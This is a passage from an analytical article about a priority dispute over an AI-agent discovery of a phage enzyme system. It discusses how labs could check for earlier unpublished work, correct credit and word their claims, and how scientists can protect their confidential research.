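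ClaimNov splits a proposal into separate claims and compares each with earlier work. This would suit ART, where only the array and the partner gene were supposed to be new. But all of the checks had trouble finding the source of a single borrowed claim. Liu and colleagues collected 160 conference submissions in which a reviewer had named an earlier paper as the source of one contribution. For each submission, they mixed that paper with about 19 others. ClaimNov ranked the named paper first for 21% of the submissions, compared with 37% for a simple similarity search and about 5% expected from guessing.

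Searching a pool of 20 papers is also easier than searching millions, as a lab has to do. All the proposals were about AI, and the same model wrote the disguises and served as the judge. It is therefore unclear how well the results apply to phage genomics.

Other tests give less reason for confidence. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) compared models with human experts on 1,381 research ideas. The models' reasoning closely resembled the experts', but they often reached different verdicts on novelty. So a lab shouldn't rely on an agent's report just because its comparison with earlier work reads well. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of research agents, cites a study with more than 100 language-processing researchers. In that study, models agreed with expert reviewers less than other people did.

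Even a perfect version of these checks would have passed ART, unless somebody had published the array.

### Asking specialists

Specialists often know about work that nobody has published, so asking them is the cheapest check that might have found Mestre's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each specialist has a 30% chance of knowing about an earlier finding. If their knowledge is independent, the chance that none of five knows is

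0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17

or about 17%. With ten specialists it falls to about 3%.

But specialists talk to each other, so their knowledge isn't really independent. Suppose instead that there is a 50% chance that the earlier team has talked about its finding at meetings. If it has, each specialist has a 60% chance of having heard, and if it hasn't, none of them knows. Each specialist still has a 30% chance overall, but the chance that all five miss the finding is now

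0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.51

Asking fifty people would hardly reduce this. It is more useful to ask the people most likely to have done the earlier work themselves.

The relevant specialists were easy to identify in the case of ART. Feng Zhang, who read Anthropic's preprint, had worked on the UG/Abi survey with Mestre and colleagues. If Anthropic had asked him who else should see the preprint, Mestre would have been a natural suggestion. At an illustrative rate of $500 an hour, having five specialists each spend two hours on the report would cost $5,000. Ginkgo's test of the enzymes cost nearly three times as much.

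Asking rivals about their work could give the finding away. The risk is especially high for ART because the whole discovery fits into one sentence, and anyone who heard it could look for the arrays in public genomes the same day. The lab could ask more vaguely what people are doing with phage reverse transcriptases. But specialists would then have to describe their unpublished work to a company that can put 950 agents on a problem, and Mestre might sensibly have declined to answer.

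A lab can avoid most of these problems by posting a preprint before it publicizes a discovery. Once the report is public and dated, the lab can show it to anyone. Anthropic released its report with the announcement and posted it on bioRxiv 18 days later. It could instead have posted the report there two weeks before the announcement, under a plain title, and emailed it to everyone who publishes on these enzymes. Mestre's objection appeared in The New York Times within four days of the announcement, so two weeks would probably have been enough time for objections to surface.

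Labs also have an incentive not to ask around about earlier work, because if they hear of any, they can no longer say they were unaware of it. Journals could counter this by requiring authors to say whom they consulted.

### Outside review before release

Anthropic released the ART report without peer review, which usually takes months. A lab that doesn't want to wait that long could pay two or three specialists to spend a week reviewing a report, under an agreement not to discuss or use what they read. The lab should ask them to look for earlier work that anticipated the finding, since the experts in Gupta and Pruthi's study found many borrowed proposals when given that instruction. Reviewers can also catch problems unrelated to priority, such as the lack of a test of whether the ART enzyme works.

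OpenAI moved towards this in October when it recruited outside "shepherds" for its mathematical results. Confidential early access is common elsewhere. Journals send papers to reporters several days before publication, and the reporters show them to other scientists for comment. In computer security, Google's Project Zero usually gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details.

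The reviewers best able to recognise earlier work may be competitors. If a lab and a competitor don't trust each other, both could give a short, sealed description of their findings to a third party, such as a journal editor or a national academy, who would say only whether the descriptions match. Somebody would have to set this up and pay for it. Mathematicians have begun to organise a common response to AI companies. According to *Mathematicians warn of AI threats to profession as industry encroaches*, 16 researchers spent eight months on the Leiden Declaration, published in June 2026, and the International Mathematical Union endorsed it. Biologists would need a similarly recognised body to handle the sealed descriptions.

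### Checking for overlap with customers' data

Anthropic would probably have found Mestre's drafts if it had searched its customers' chats for mentions of ART before the announcement, but the search itself would have breached confidentiality. Anthropic would also have learned that a customer was working on the same system, which would have given it a reason to publish faster. In the Navier–Stokes case, a rumour was enough to make OpenAI start its agents. European law is another obstacle, because it generally limits companies to using personal data for the purposes they stated when they collected it.

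A lab can search its training data with fewer problems, since the model has already learned from that text. In 2025 the non-profit institute Ai2 released OLMoTrace, a tool that takes a passage written by one of its open models and, within seconds, finds where the same words occur in trillions of tokens of training data. Anthropic could build something similar and look up the identifiers of the ART enzymes. The search could reveal a customer's chat that should not have been in the training data. It would also work as a second literature search, because the training data presumably includes much of the public web.

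It seems best to compare the chats themselves only when a customer asks. A method called private set intersection lets two parties find which items appear on both their lists without revealing the rest. Google used a version of it in 2019 to let people check whether their passwords had leaked without revealing them to the company. Mestre's team and Anthropic could compare their lists of phage genomes the same way. Most of the effort would go into setting up the software.

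### Releasing the agents' transcripts

The search transcripts would help most in judging how much of the discovery was Claude's. If outsiders could read the opening prompt and the session in which ART was found, they could see whether anyone had steered the agents towards repeats.

A recent experiment shows that a release on this scale is practical. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes how 936 agents, run by 35 laboratories, wrote 936 studies in twelve weeks. The manuscripts, code, data, reviews and chat logs are public, as is a ledger that links 1.92 million reported numbers to the files behind them. Most of the studies were about small language models, though, so the organisers had few secrets to protect. Anthropic's 949 sessions presumably contain leads that it still wants to follow up, including leads in the other 18 reports. It could release the sessions about ART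 and keep the rest private. Claude Science already attaches the full message history to each figure it makes, so Anthropic is used to keeping records of this kind.

Few people would read more than a fraction of 215.6 million tokens. Trattner (2026), in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, proposes that researchers keep a short record, during the work, of which choices AI shaped. For ART, it could be as short as this:

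- People chose to study reverse transcriptases.
- An agent turned aside to examine an unusual one from a phage.
- The same agent looked at the DNA beside its gene and noticed the repeats.
- People picked that report out of the 19.

Anyone could have checked the company's various descriptions of Claude's role against those four lines.

An ordinary disclosure takes even less effort. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) wants journals and conferences in the mathematical sciences to require detailed ones, and he opens with an example. He says that he used GPT-5.6 Sol to find and check facts, remind him of words and help with the bibliography, and that all of the writing is human. Trattner complains that journals ask whether researchers used AI but not which choices it shaped. Kretschmer's example is specific enough to partly address this, but an essay involves fewer such choices than a search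 through 200,000 enzyme clusters.

Scientists seem to want this kind of access. EconoTimes' *Ai2 study finds scientists want checks on AI research agents* (2026) reports on interviews with 17 American researchers, who wanted to be able to check how agents carry out their work. They disagreed about which uses are acceptable, and the sample is too small to represent scientists as a whole.

### Correcting credit afterwards

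A lab will learn of some earlier work only after it announces a discovery, so it should decide in advance how to handle a claim like Mestre's. It could name a contact, promise a reply within a fixed time and pay an independent biologist to read the claimant's dated files in confidence. Each claim would take perhaps a few days of work, and the lab would face some embarrassment if the claimant were right.

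Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, argues that these scientists must oversee the agents, disclose what the agents contributed, and address questions and concerns from other scientists and the public. Anthropic has only partly met the last duty, because it replied to the Times but not to CNN.

A correction should also be easy to find. bioRxiv keeps the old versions of revised preprints so readers can see what changed, but a company can edit its web page without leaving a trace. Anthropic modified the ART announcement on 7 October, after Mestre had objected, but the introduction still credits Claude with discovering the system. A dated note at the top, saying that another group reports having seen the arrays earlier, would take a few minutes to write. A better model is OpenAI's public repository for its October mathematics papers, which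 has a procedure for revisions.

The agents in the 936-agent experiment were fairly good at correcting themselves. Of the 62 agents in the first laboratory, 20 publicly corrected claims they had made, often within hours and before the study appeared. But they were correcting their own results, and a company has more to lose when it credits somebody else.

### Wording the claim

Nobody can search private notebooks, so a lab should not make claims that depend on what is in them. "The first to notice" was such a claim, because it covered everyone in the field, whether or not they had published. "Not previously described in print" would have been a safe description of the ART array, as far as anyone has shown, and Mestre could have agreed with it.

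Anthropic has used several wordings of intermediate strength. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* reports the company as saying that nobody had catalogued the pattern before, which outsiders can check against databases. According to 张, Anthropic replied to Mestre that Claude's unique contribution was to recognise that the enzymes belong to a larger system. If Mestre's dates are right, "unique" is wrong, because his team had recognised at least part of that system a year earlier. The most careful wording is in Anthropic's page description for search engines and social media, which says that Claude agents "found an enzyme system whose function is still unknown".

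A lab can also use narrow wording as an excuse for not searching. Even if it hasn't searched, it can truthfully say that it knows of no earlier work. The statement is more useful if the lab adds which databases it searched, when, and which specialists it asked.

AI labs may not need to exaggerate a discovery to get attention for it. In 2014, Petroc Sumner and colleagues studied 462 press releases on health research from British universities and found little evidence that exaggeration brought more coverage. An AI company's first discovery in biology would surely have made the news without it. The study also found that when a release overstated cause and effect, 81% of the news stories about it did so too, compared with 18% when the release was accurate.

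### What scientists can do

Scientists who use commercial AI can turn off training on their chats. Working through a university contract is better, because the university can enforce it. These precautions work only if the whole team follows them. Scientists can also disconnect services such as Google Drive and Slack when a task doesn't need them.

Some researchers have gone further since the ART and Navier–Stokes disputes. Sandra Laurentino, who studies reproductive epigenetics at the University of Münster, told reporters that she now uses AI only to find errors in code, after replacing the names of parameters and variables with generic labels. Samuel Mehr, a cognitive scientist at the University of Auckland, forbids students in his laboratory to upload protected information to commercial models and advises them not to use the models for any part of their research. Laurentino's method keeps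 most of the benefit of using AI, but it would not have helped much with ART, because a DNA sequence can be recognized whatever the file is called. Mehr's policy is safer but gives up more of that benefit, which matters particularly for a small group that can't afford a programmer. A group with suitable computers can also run a downloadable model, so that its data stays on its own machines.

David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the non-profit Evitable, warns that research may not stay private even if scientists opt out of training or avoid these systems altogether. According to 张, the Financial Times pointed out that someone reviewing a scientist's confidential grant application might upload it to a chatbot. The Wellcome Trust and other funders have banned this, and applicants can ask whether their funder has such a rule.

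None of this protects anyone from an independent discovery. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Resolution, expects agents to keep getting ahead of scientists even if they never see private data, because the published record gives them so much to work from. Sara Hooker, a co-founder of the start-up Adaption, thinks agents are still poor at asking the questions that lead to discoveries. If she is right, scientists should be most careful about revealing which question they are working on, because an agent may be able to do much of the rest.

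If Irving is right, the main protection is to publish sooner. Biologists don't have to wait until they can explain a whole system, because the journal microPublication Biology reviews and publishes short articles with a single result. A short article on the arrays in 2025 would have given Mestre a dated public record and Claude's agent something to find in its literature search. It would also have shown his competitors where to look, and a doctoral student with one system to write up might reasonably hesitate. Journals' protection for scooped authors reduces that risk, and a student can reduce it further by having the rest of the analysis well under way before the short article comes out.
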